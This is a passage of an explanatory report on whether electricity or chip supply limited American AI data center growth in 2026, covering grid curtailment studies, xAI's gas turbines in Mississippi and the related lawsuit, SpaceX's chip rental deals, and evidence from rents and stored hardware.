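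If *L* is existing demand in a given hour, *N* the new demand and *P* the seasonal peak, the new customers must cut max(0, *L* + *N* − *P*) in that hour. The curtailment rate is the sum of these cuts over a year divided by 8,760 × *N*, the most the new customers could use in that year. Norris and colleagues raised *N* on each grid until the rate, averaged over the nine years, reached a chosen limit.

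If data centers accepted cuts of up to 0.25 percent of their annual electricity use, the grids could take 76 GW of new demand. That rises to 98 GW at 0.5 percent and 126 GW at 1 percent. A 0.25 percent cut equals about 22 hours a year of complete shutdown, but in practice the cuts would be shallower and more frequent, affecting about 85 hours a year and lasting 1.7 hours on average. In 88 percent of those hours, the data centers could keep at least half their power.

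The result is compatible with CSIS's statement that the country has effectively no spare capacity. CSIS is describing the hours of highest demand, and the Duke study assumes that new customers will draw less power from the grid during those hours. For comparison with the study's 76 GW, the AI company Anthropic estimated that the whole American AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028.

The estimate's most serious weakness is that it ignores transmission. A grid may generate enough power at three in the morning but lack a line to carry it to the data center, a problem that delays many sites. The study also ignores how long plants take to start up and how fast they can change their output. It assumes that a grid can meet summer-peak demand in April or October, when owners often shut plants down for maintenance. However, it also leaves out the reserve capacity that utilities keep above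 their expected peak, which makes the estimate more cautious.

The spare capacity is also spread around the country, often far from where developers want it. At the 0.25 percent limit, all of PJM could take about 13 GW and ERCOT 6.5 GW. Some of that has probably been used already, because the demand data stop in 2024 and American generation has grown by about 5 percent since then.

Norris and colleagues say their study does not mean the country can meet its needs without new plants and lines. The Council on Foreign Relations cites the study as showing that about 100 GW could connect in the near term with no upgrades to power supply or delivery. The study can't support the claim about delivery because it did not model power lines.

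Data centers can cut their use of grid power by delaying training runs, moving work to another region, or drawing on batteries and backup generators. Google has already reduced non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska and elsewhere. Users' requests are harder to postpone than training, and pollution rules restrict how often a site may run its diesel generators. A four-hour battery would cover a typical cut, but perhaps not a long winter storm.

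The grid operator also has to account for a data center's promise to cut its power use. If its engineers assume that the data center will draw full power when the grid is most strained, they will still require all the upgrades. In 2022, ERCOT introduced an interim process that lets it treat some large customers as flexible in its studies, and the California utility PG&E has a pilot program that connects customers faster if they accept limits when the system is under strain. Once the upgrades are finished, a customer that has paid for a full connection can stop making the cuts.

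### Whether AI companies can buy their way out

In early 2025, CSIS called electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. It said even access to advanced chips was a secondary concern, because the large cloud companies couldn't power the chips they already had. By January 2026, those companies were telling TSMC's C.C. Wei that chips were the bottleneck, although they had their own reasons for saying so.

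Epoch AI's December 2025 essay *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, because AI companies can afford expensive electricity. The arithmetic supports this argument. A 1 GW data center running at full power all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so paying $50 more than usual per megawatt-hour would add $438 million to its annual costs. Fifty dollars per megawatt-hour is 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than a quarter of what American households pay for electricity.

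The data center itself costs far more. Works in Progress expects the 1.2 GW Abilene campus to cost well over $40 billion, or at least $33 billion per gigawatt. Spread over five years, a plausible working life for the chips, that is $6.7 billion per gigawatt each year. Paying the higher price for electricity adds less than 7 percent to this. Once a company has bought the equipment, leaving it idle for 24 days would lose as much money as paying the higher electricity price for a year. On the same assumptions, giving up 0.25 percent of the year to help the grid wastes about $17 million of equipment time per gigawatt, so accepting a flexible connection would be worthwhile even if it brought power only a day or two sooner.

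These figures exaggerate the cost of a delay for a company that has not yet bought its chips, since it can postpone the order or send the chips to another site. They also depend on the AI business earning enough to justify the investment. Still, the gap is so wide that the price of electricity is unlikely to stop an otherwise worthwhile project. The Memphis generators, which CSIS uses to show how badly developers want power, fit Epoch's argument just as well, because xAI paid more and got its electricity sooner.

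xAI's approach might not work for every company at once. A rich company can outbid a utility for a turbine already on the production line, but then the utility has to wait, and the number of turbines that year stays the same. Epoch's argument is therefore strongest for a single company, or for the industry over a period long enough for suppliers to expand. It is weaker for the whole industry over the next year or two, the period Musk was talking about.

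Higher prices bring more equipment, but slowly. Transformer costs rose by 80 percent between 2020 and 2024 while waits grew longer. A manufacturer has to build a factory and train workers before it can make more transformers, and the factory may sit idle if the AI boom ends. A new transmission line needs permits and the use of land belonging to many owners, any of whom may object.

Developers also cannot normally pay to move up the queue. American grids have generally studied connection requests in the order they arrive, for little or no charge, so a finished data center with chips installed may wait behind a speculative project that will never be built. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a faster queue. PJM and two other large grids have also proposed letting some projects go first, but they would choose those projects by how ready they are or how much they help the system.

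Politics can stop a project no matter how much the developer is willing to pay. On 3 August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott paused all new data center connections to the ERCOT grid until the state had audited the projects in the queue. Texas had been the easiest large state to connect in. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Sonal Patel, 2026) reports that the research firm BNEF estimates the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost them up to $15 billion, or about $300 million per gigawatt. A one-gigawatt data center would spend roughly that much on the $50 premium in eight months.

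*Oncor weighs impact of Texas data center freeze on nearly 300-GW load* (Penrod, 2026) reported that even executives at Sempra, the parent company of the Texas utility Oncor, endorsed the pause, citing growing public opposition to data centers. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December. Texas environmental regulators resumed reviewing data center permits in November, according to *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026), but projects also need a grid connection. In Virginia, the board of Loudoun County, the center of the Northern Virginia data center industry, voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline carried with DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

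## The gas-powered data centers Musk built in Memphis

Musk's AI company, xAI, ran into the power limit well before he spoke at Davos. It wanted to run more chips in Memphis, Tennessee, than the local grid could power in time, so it brought in gas turbines on trailers. By July 2026 it had a power plant just over the state line in Mississippi that rivaled that state's largest. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and now calls the business SpaceXAI.

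### The first site

xAI opened its first Memphis data center, Colossus, in 2024 and ran it mainly on gas turbines. A 150-megawatt substation connected the site to the grid in early 2025. Teslarati reports that this halved the use of turbines, and that Megapacks, container-sized batteries made by Tesla, provided backup. xAI expected a second substation that autumn, after which it would keep the remaining turbines only as a reserve.

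The first 100,000 chips needed about 150 megawatts, by EPRI's figures. The site now holds more than 220,000 chips, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Some of the later chips are Blackwells, which each need about twice as much power as the original H100s. At full load the site probably needs between 330 and 510 megawatts, depending on how many of the chips are Blackwells, so one substation would not be enough.

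### A power plant across the state line

The second project, Colossus 2, is much larger. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a group of data centers in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi, that form part of a single "gigawatt-scale" training cluster. The main power site is in Southaven. Gaffney explains in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that the grid could not deliver enough electricity on the company's schedule, so the company used portable turbines rather than wait for a conventional plant or a utility upgrade.

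According to a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organization, xAI began installing the turbines in August 2025 and had at least 27 by April 2026, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. A WIRED report reposted on traeai counted 46 in May. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported 59, citing regulators' emails, in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. State regulators counted 69 later that month. Gaffney puts the plant's capacity in July at about 1,775 megawatts.

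The company therefore added nearly 1.8 GW in about eleven months. For a typical American power plant with a grid agreement signed in 2023, getting that agreement alone had taken almost three years.

The portable turbines are meant to be temporary. In March 2026, xAI received a permit for a permanent plant of 41 turbines in Southaven, which Gizmodo says will serve both Colossus sites. *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the plant's capacity as 1.2 GW. In July, the company agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines as the permanent ones start up.

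SpaceX's prospectus disclosed an agreement to buy $805 million of turbines through 2029 and a pending deal for $2 billion of mobile turbines and related items. Musk also personally bought APR Energy, which rents out mobile turbines and has about 1 GW of them, according to 董 in *马斯克解决发电瓶颈！SpaceX要自产“燃气轮机叶片*. Morgan Stanley estimates that his deals could bring him 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2027.

Solar power played little part, although Musk had praised it highly at Davos. The Next Web points out that Tesla, which sells solar equipment, barely appears in the prospectus as a power supplier. The reason is the amount of equipment and land solar would need. Replacing 1,775 megawatts of continuous gas power would take 7 to 9 GW of panels at the capacity factors Musk used on stage, and they would cover 60 to 80 square miles at the density Patel assumed. The site would also need enough batteries to get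 through the night. Musk said in August that gas would have to supplement solar for some years.

### What the batteries do

Batteries are used differently at a site that trains AI models, where they smooth out rapid swings in demand. During training, thousands of chips work through a batch of data together, pause to exchange results, and start again. They use much less power during the pause, so demand at a large site can fall by hundreds of megawatts and recover within seconds.

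Turbines have difficulty following such swings. A turbine changes its output by burning more or less fuel, and its heavy rotor takes time to respond. The rotor speeds up when demand suddenly drops and slows down when demand jumps, which shifts the frequency of the electricity. A large enough shift makes protective equipment disconnect the turbine or the chips. A plant serving one data center lacks the many other generators and customers that absorb these shocks on a big grid.

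Suppose a site's demand alternates between 1,000 and 600 megawatts, with five seconds at each level. With batteries, the turbines can run steadily at 800 megawatts. The batteries supply 200 megawatts while the chips are busy and absorb 200 while the chips pause. Each swing moves only about 0.28 megawatt-hours, so the batteries need to deliver a lot of power at once but only briefly. They respond in a fraction of a second because they have no rotor to speed up or slow down, and they can also fill in for a few minutes when a turbine fails.

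### Checking the 1.2 million chips

Musk wrote on X that there would be "around 1.2M Blackwells at Colossus 2 by end of year" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath says power is the real bottleneck in AI, not chips*, 2026). Those chips would need about 3.6 GW of generation at the ratio he gave Patel in February, 330,000 chips per gigawatt. That is more than Memphis's summer peak demand of about 3 GW, a figure based on Teslarati's statement that 1 GW is about a third of the peak.

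A lower estimate comes from the satellite SpaceX has designed to carry what Musk calls a rack of computing. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) gives the satellite's power as 150 kilowatts at peak and 120 sustained, and quotes a SpaceX engineer who bases the sustained figure on experience with xAI. The table assumes that the rack holds 72 chips, like Nvidia's. Its last row applies if Musk counts the two dies in each Blackwell package as separate chips, as Huang seems to have done.

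| Basis | Power per "Blackwell" | Power for 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's ratio, with cooling and spare generators | 3.0 kW | 3.6 GW |
| Racks at peak, without cooling | 2.1 kW | 2.5 GW |
| Racks in sustained use, without cooling | 1.7 kW | 2.0 GW |
| Musk's ratio, counting each package as two | 1.5 kW | 1.8 GW |

Every estimate of the known generation is below 3.6 GW. The permanent plant's 1.2 GW would run about 400,000 chips by Musk's ratio, and the 1.775 GW in place in July would run about 590,000. 董 cites 2 GW as the off-grid gas power the company planned to have running around Memphis by the end of the year, enough for 660,000 chips. If every temporary turbine stayed until the whole permanent plant was running, the total would be just under 3 GW, enough for about 980,000. Even that may be too high, because the July figure could include some permanent turbines and the permanent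 plant also has to supply Colossus 1.

Musk's number is still possible. The planned 2 GW would be about the right amount of power if he was counting dies. It would also run 1.2 million complete chips in sustained use, but with nothing left for cooling or breakdowns. Grid power could make up some of the difference. He may also have meant only that the chips would be on the site by December, in which case some of them might not have the power to run, the problem he warned about.

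### The dispute over permits and pollution

People who live near the Southaven plant complain mainly about noise and exhaust. Taylor Logsdon, who lives nearby, told Gaffney that the noise keeps her children awake and that she doesn't think the family could afford to move. Gaffney describes the noise as a constant drone, like a plane taking off and never leaving, and says a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle it. Stanciuc reports that about 94 percent of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black.

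The turbines also emit nitrogen oxides, which form when a hot flame makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine, and which are a main cause of smog. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports the NAACP's estimate that the 27 turbines in its original complaint could emit about 1,700 tons a year. A later Tom's Hardware article, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, gives more than 5,000 tons, plus 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The plant's growth from 495 to 1,775 megawatts could account for the difference, since scaling up the 1,700 tons in proportion gives about 6,100. Both figures are allegations about what the plant could emit, not measurements.

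xAI and the NAACP disagree over whether the company legally needed an air permit before it started the temporary turbines. Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that it did not. The regulator considered the turbines mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months. xAI says it relied on that advice. The NAACP says the turbines together make up an unpermitted power plant, and it sued in April 2026 under the federal Clean Air Act. It wants the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

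In June, the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side and asked the court to dismiss it. The Defense Department called the data center critical to national security (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). The department is also an xAI customer and awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025.

The court denied the government's request on 19 October. On 30 October, Judge Debra M. Brown also denied xAI's motion to dismiss. She found that the state had "fairly notified" the company of its view, but that this view did not bind a federal court. She also found that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted. She has not yet decided whether xAI must pay penalties or install controls.

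Mississippi's permit board, however, upheld the permanent plant's permit after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). The company can therefore keep building its long-term power supply while it defends how it got the first 1.8 GW.

Even with a heavy fine, the company might have been better off not waiting. If the court counted each of the original 27 turbines as one violation a day for a full year, the maximum penalty would be about $1.2 billion. The energy data firm Cleanview estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, or $5 billion to $6 billion for 495 megawatts. An order to shut turbines down would hurt the company far more than a fine. Other developers now have less reason to copy the method, because they can't rely on a state's assurance that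 putting a power plant on trailers makes it exempt.

### Making turbine blades

SpaceX is also trying to ease the shortage of blades and vanes that Musk described to Patel. Vaughan's *SpaceX Lays Groundwork For Turbine-Blade Factory to Solve Data Center Power Crunch* first reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing to make these parts itself. It would build a foundry in Bastrop, Texas, where it already has a factory for its Starlink internet business. Musk confirmed the plan and said it could bring turbines into service up to 18 months sooner.

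The parts are hard to make because they work in gas at 3,000 to 3,600 degrees Fahrenheit, about 800 degrees above the melting point of their metal. They survive because manufacturers cast narrow channels inside them for cooling air and coat the outside with ceramic. Only four companies in the world have mastered the casting, according to 董, or three, according to Musk. SpaceX has some relevant experience. Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, says castings for the fuel pumps in its Raptor rocket engines use the same alloys, furnaces and skilled workers, so one foundry could serve both businesses.

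By the end of August, SpaceX had advertised for engineers and a programmer to work on a turbine blade line, and satellite images showed two new buildings beside the Starlink factory. Corey Trinetti, a researcher who follows AI infrastructure, had found no permits or construction filings for a foundry in Texas records. Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, believes Musk can succeed, but Jigar Shah, who ran the Biden administration's energy loan office, says only someone who doesn't know how to build infrastructure would think so.

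Musk's 18-month saving is plausible for a turbine that is complete except for its blades, and it matches what he told Patel in February. But the saving begins only once the foundry produces good castings and a turbine maker has tested and accepted them. A bad blade can wreck the machine, so approval is unlikely to be quick. The foundry could help with a shortage in 2028 or 2029, but not with the one Musk predicted for late 2026.

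### Renting out the chips

SpaceX rents much of its computing capacity to competitors. In May 2026 it signed agreements to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 and some of Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees for the first two months, according to the prospectus as quoted by Willison (2026). That comes to nearly $45 billion over the full term.

Google agreed in June to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for the use of Nvidia chips. Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026) reports that the contract covers about 110,000 chips and runs from October 2026 to June 2029, which brings the total to about $30 billion. The figure in the headline of The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) is in Singapore dollars. If SpaceX failed to provide the chips by 30 September,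 Google could cancel after a one-month grace period.

Google's price is about $8,400 per chip per month, or $11.50 an hour. A chip that needs three kilowatts uses about 2,190 kilowatt-hours a month. Even at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American households pay, that electricity would cost about $440, or 5 percent of the rent. Most of the rest has to cover the chips and the building, but SpaceX could pay far more than the usual price for electricity and still make a profit. Assuming three kilowatts per chip, Google is paying about $33 million a year per megawatt, around three times Cleanview's estimate of what AI data centers earn.

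These deals support Epoch AI's argument that a rich company can buy its way past the power shortage. In *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, Bryant (2026) calls SpaceX's rates "astronomical" and says the company is unusually good at bringing computing capacity online quickly. Its customers are paying for that speed as well as for the chips.

They also complicate Musk's account of his own business. Anthropic was short of computing, and SpaceX said in the prospectus that their deal let it "monetize unused compute capacity". So in the spring of 2026, SpaceX had more working chips than its own AI models needed and too few profitable uses for the rest.

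The rentals changed SpaceX's finances within months. Its AI segment lost $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, revenue had reached $7.56 billion, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). Anthropic's fees would account for about half of that, $3.75 billion. Google's payments were not due to start until October.

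SpaceX is spending the money faster than it comes in. Its capital spending, which also covers rockets and satellites, was $19.6 billion in the third quarter. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the company expects to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth. Data centers and turbines take years to pay for themselves, but Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice.

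## Whether chips outran electricity in 2026

By early December 2026, at least one large cloud company had AI chips it could not power, but there was no sign of the general surplus Musk had said might arrive by the end of the year. Buyers were still competing for nearly everything Nvidia could make. Nobody publishes a count of idle chips, so the evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from people with a commercial interest.

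### What would count as evidence

The clearest proof that chips outran electricity would be a large stock of finished chips that their owners can't turn on for lack of power. The reason they are idle matters because some chips are always waiting to be delivered or installed. If that takes three months and output grows 45 percent a year, about 29 percent of the chips made in 2026, or nearly 9 GW, would not be running at the end of the year even if every data center had plenty of power.

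An electricity shortage can also occur without leaving chips idle. Amazon typically buys servers "a few months" before a data center opens, according to managers cited by Bryant. Suppose it expects a site to open in September and plans to buy the servers in June. In April the utility announces that the power will come six months late. Amazon moves the order to December, and Nvidia sells the June servers to another customer whose site is ready. The lack of power has delayed Amazon, but no chips are in storage and Nvidia's sales show no drop. Sales would fall only if too few other customers had power.

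A company can also free up power for new chips by removing old ones, which do less computing with the same electricity. BloombergNEF suggests doing this while new sites are delayed. Few people would then notice the chips left without power, because they would be old ones.

High rental prices for chips show that working chips are scarce, which could be due to a shortage of either chips or power. A company that rents a chip by the hour is paying for one that someone has already installed, cooled and powered, so a surplus of chips sitting in warehouses would not push rents down. A better test would compare the price of an uninstalled chip with the price of empty data center space that has power. If electricity were the limit, sellers would have to discount the chips while the space became more expensive.

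### Chips in warehouses

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in November 2025, two months before Davos, that his problem was no longer the supply of chips, and that he could have chips sitting in inventory that he couldn't plug in. He lacked "warm shells", an industry term for finished buildings with power and cooling that are ready for servers. The shortage therefore included buildings as well as electricity. Nadella did not say how many chips were waiting.

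Amazon was keeping racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips in intermediate warehouses because the data centers they were meant for had space for more racks but not enough power to turn them on, according to 华尔街见闻's summary of an October 2026 Business Insider report. The report drew on internal documents and a recording of a staff meeting. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of these racks in August and about $3 billion a month after that. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) also reported that some sites were not ready for the racks.

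An Amazon spokesperson replied that the company normally keeps hardware near a site until the power is ready, and called this good business practice. That is reasonable for a few weeks' storage, but at least one of Amazon's supply chain teams had no clear forecast of how it would get the racks into data centers. An internal dashboard called "Secured Power at Risk" tracked transmission bottlenecks and the clauses under which Amazon could lose its share of grid power if a project missed a deadline.

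The documents also show why Amazon had bought the racks so early. It used to pay for equipment after installing it, but under a new process called "Early Rack Receipt", it takes ownership before the racks reach the data center. According to Business Insider, competition for Nvidia's chips was so fierce that Amazon had to secure them before it had anywhere to put them. If so, the stockpile is evidence of both shortages, because Amazon would have had less reason to fill warehouses if it could have counted on buying the same racks three months later.

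The amount is small compared with the industry's output. Amazon expected about $14 billion of GB300 racks from August to November. At the Abilene campus's price, racks cost about $20 billion per gigawatt if they make up 60 percent of a data center's cost. Amazon's racks would therefore need around 0.7 GW of power. Even if Amazon had stored all of them, they would be a little over 2 percent of the roughly 30 GW of AI chips made in 2026. Other companies may have had similar stocks without anyone leaking the information.

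### What the $350 billion contains

Bryant also reported that AI companies hold nearly $350 billion of assets not yet in use, according to 华尔街见闻's summary of his column. The summary gives no breakdown. In company accounts, such assets normally include land under development, half-finished buildings, transformers, cooling equipment and servers waiting for installation, so the total can't show how many chips lack power.

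A large total is also normal for an industry building this fast. Moody's Ratings, cited by Fortune, forecasts that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave will invest about $785 billion in 2026. If the $350 billion belongs to roughly the same companies, it equals a little over five months of their investment. Large data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so several months of spending would be tied up in unfinished sites even if every project were on time.

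Some of the total is probably chips on their way to data centers. Nvidia's data center revenue was about $108 billion in its latest quarter, so a three-month wait for installation would leave about that much of its equipment idle even if every site had enough power.

### Delayed construction

By October 2026, half of the large data center projects announced for the year had not broken ground, according to the market intelligence firm Currence, which Bryant cites. This is not strong evidence for Musk's claim, because projects that had not broken ground by October would not have needed chips by December.

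In February, the research firm Sightline Climate found that developers planned to open at least 16 GW of large data centers worldwide in 2026 but were building only 5 GW. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that the other 11 GW showed no signs of construction. Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of the projects to be delayed, compared with 26 percent in 2025, according to Latitude Media (2026). Sightline blamed power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition. Developers had not disclosed where the electricity would come from for a quarter of the 140 projects.

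Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that Sightline counted the wrong projects. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, tracks construction through permits and satellite images. They found that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW in the United States, not counting sites that other developers were building for them. Many of the supposedly late projects were only press-release announcements from newcomers. One, a 5 GW campus in Texas called Data City, was supposed to open its first 300 MW in 2026, but satellite images showed no progress and its developer's website had little besides a contact button.

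SemiAnalysis sells rival forecasts, so it has a reason to disparage Sightline's, but chip sales support its criticism. Sightline's 16 GW was nearly triple what it counted as built in 2025, so it must have counted about 6 GW that year. Manufacturers sold about 16 GW of AI chips in 2025. If only 6 GW of space had opened, companies would have had no room to install most of those chips and would have struggled to hide so many. Sightline probably missed much of the construction.

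SemiAnalysis forecast how much capacity large cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026. That forecast changed by only about 1 percent between December 2025 and June 2026, and its forecast for space they would lease from other developers changed by less than 5 percent. These small changes mean that delays through June were no worse than SemiAnalysis had already assumed, not that there was enough power. Texas paused new grid connections in August.

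Some projects were very late, though, and not always because of electricity. The cloud company Nebius planned to have 100 megawatts running in New Jersey by the end of 2025. In mid-December it had about 25 megawatts, partly because its developer was still installing the cooling equipment for the next 25.

Oracle's campus in New Mexico, Project Jupiter, is a clearer case of a power shortage. Oracle planned to power it with gas turbines, but state regulators doubted that the turbines could stay within the pollution limits Oracle had applied for. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but still need a new gas pipeline. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators began a full review of the route. Oracle can pay for generators, but so far it has not been able to secure a route for the pipeline. It told investors in June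 that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first power in 2029.

### Morgan Stanley's forecast

Morgan Stanley came closest to endorsing Musk's prediction. In a report that Bryant quoted in October, the bank's analysts wrote that there were "more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them." They were describing the present, although "places" could mean buildings as well as power. Their best-known number is a forecast that, through 2028, American data center developers will lack about a third of the electricity needed to run the chips the bank expects companies to sell.

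Morgan Stanley has revised its forecast of the US power shortfall several times. *Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power*, an Investing.com report from late 2025, gives a shortfall of 44 GW before workarounds such as on-site generation, and a smaller deficit of roughly 13 GW. In March 2026, Fortune reported a net shortfall of 9 to 18 GW, or 12 to 25 percent of the power needed. By August it was reporting 38 GW for 2026 to 2028. Like the earlier 44 GW, that seems to be a figure before workarounds, so it does not show that the shortfall had tripled since March.

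The March figures imply that American data centers would need 72 to 75 GW of new power. If the 38 GW reported in August is the one-third reported in October, they would need about 114 GW. On that reading, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast mainly because it expected companies to sell many more chips, rather than because it had become more pessimistic about electricity. The 114 GW figure is plausible, because if output rises from 30 GW in 2026 to 50 GW in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028, and North America keeps taking about 70 percent of it, the region would receive about 105 GW of chips.

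The shortfall forecast subtracts predicted power from the power that predicted chips will need, so moderate errors in either can change the result a lot. If the need is 114 GW and the shortfall is 38 GW, Morgan Stanley expects 76 GW of supply. Ten percent fewer chips and 10 percent more power would halve the shortfall to about 19 GW. The bank attributes the problem largely to local decisions that the federal government can't overrule, and those are hard to forecast. The total also doesn't show how much of the shortage falls in 2026, and most of the chips come later.

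Nvidia also warns in its latest financial report that shortages of land, power, buildings or capital could limit its future results, according to 华尔街见闻's summary. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't mean that customers had already run out of power. Nvidia's guarantee of $105 billion of OpenAI's lease obligations may be better evidence. The guarantee is meant to help SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, build data centers. SB Energy has contracts for 8.8 GW but no data center in operation. Nvidia evidently doubts that enough sites will open without its help, although the guarantee makes it easier to borrow money and doesn't directly add electricity.

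### Evidence that chips were still scarce

Rents for working chips rose through most of 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, reported in the spring that the price of renting Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, had risen 40 percent. It attributed the increase mainly to demand for Anthropic's models, and to open models and newly funded AI companies. The hourly rent of the newer B200 rose from a low of $4.29 in January to a record $6.11 in March and was $6.01 in mid-October, according to an index from the data company Silicon Data.

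A power shortage could have caused these increases, as Rich Privorotsky, a trader at Goldman Sachs, implied in October when he wrote that too much money was chasing too little powered computing. But he also noted that even the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, still rented for a respectable price, and a power shortage alone can't easily explain that. A company with plenty of new chips and too little electricity would want to unplug its A100s and use their power for Blackwells, which do far more computing per watt. That so many old chips are still running suggests that their owners couldn't easily get new ones. But some owners may have kept them because the newest racks need liquid cooling and many old buildings can't house them without expensive work.

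Nvidia's results support the same conclusion. In August, Huang said the company "needs a lot more" supply, and Nvidia indicated that production could fall about $100 billion short of demand in the coming year (Martin, 2026, *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*). Huang had reason to talk up demand, but Nvidia also expected to keep more than 70 percent of its revenue after production costs, so it was not cutting prices to clear unsold chips.

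OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had less reason to flatter chipmakers. In February 2026 he said that chips were the constraint at the time and that energy would probably become the constraint by 2027, according to TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026), a summary of a technology talk show. TSMC's C.C. Wei had said in January that cloud companies told him much the same about chips. Altman and Musk therefore differed by only about a year on when energy would become the main limit.

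### Falling rents in November

The chip rental market weakened late in the year. SpaceX cut its rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12, according to *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, which SpaceX then offered for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market rate. In an index of actual deals from the firm Ornn, rental prices for the B300 had fallen 24 percent since mid-October, and those for the B200 had fallen about 9 percent since early November.

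Falling rents suggest that the supply of working chips was catching up with what customers would pay for, rather than that Musk's predicted surplus of unpowered chips had arrived. The chips SpaceX was offering already had electricity. If a lack of power were keeping new chips switched off, working ones should have stayed scarce and expensive.

Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that the price of using AI models had plunged because of cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers used AI more but had become more careful with money, and their spending on it slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the heaviest business users were slowing their spending the most. If this continues, demand could limit AI growth before chips or electricity do.

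Despite the slump, Ornn's hourly rent for the B200 was still $8.92 in early December, up from $6.38 three months earlier, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). At such prices, a cloud company could recover the cost of its chips in about nine months.

Unsold hardware would be better evidence for Musk than falling rents. On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" that had developed within weeks. A lack of power could explain unsold servers, but so could other factors. The Information also found that some AI developers had rented more servers than they needed and were trying to rent out the extras. And new US rules restrict Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, so sellers have to find other customers for some chips.

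Those rules could worsen the American power shortage. SemiAnalysis expects suppliers to redirect some of the chips to the United States, where they would need American electricity. American companies could rent chips already running in Malaysia without using American electricity.

### How both shortages can be real

Two companies can face opposite shortages. Suppose one has power for 1 GW of chips but only 0.7 GW of chips, while another has 1 GW of chips but power for only 0.7 GW. Together they have 1.7 GW of each, but only 1.4 GW is running. The first company tells reporters that chips are the bottleneck, the second says power is, and both are correct. They could trade, much as Anthropic rented capacity that SpaceX wasn't using, but competitors don't always want to help each other, and a deal takes time.

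A region can run short of electricity even if there is enough worldwide. In the estimate Musk cited in August, nearly all of the chips without power in 2027 are in North America. Shortages can also differ between one company's sites. Amazon had 13.9 GW of American data centers in operation and another 44 GW in development across 16 states, according to Cleanview, so some of its sites could be waiting for chips while others were waiting for a substation.

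Whether chips or power is in short supply can also change from month to month. Chips leave the factory fairly steadily, but a utility may connect a few hundred megawatts in one day. A company that receives 50 megawatts of chips a month and 300 megawatts of power every six months will have idle chips just before each connection and spare power just after it, even though the two match over the year. Chips can also sit idle because a site lacks electricians, which looks the same as a lack of electricity. Prasad Kalyanaraman, who runs AI infrastructure at Amazon, described a shortage of plumbers and electricians in West Texas so severe that the company was paying for housing where they could live for two or three years.

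### The verdict on 2026

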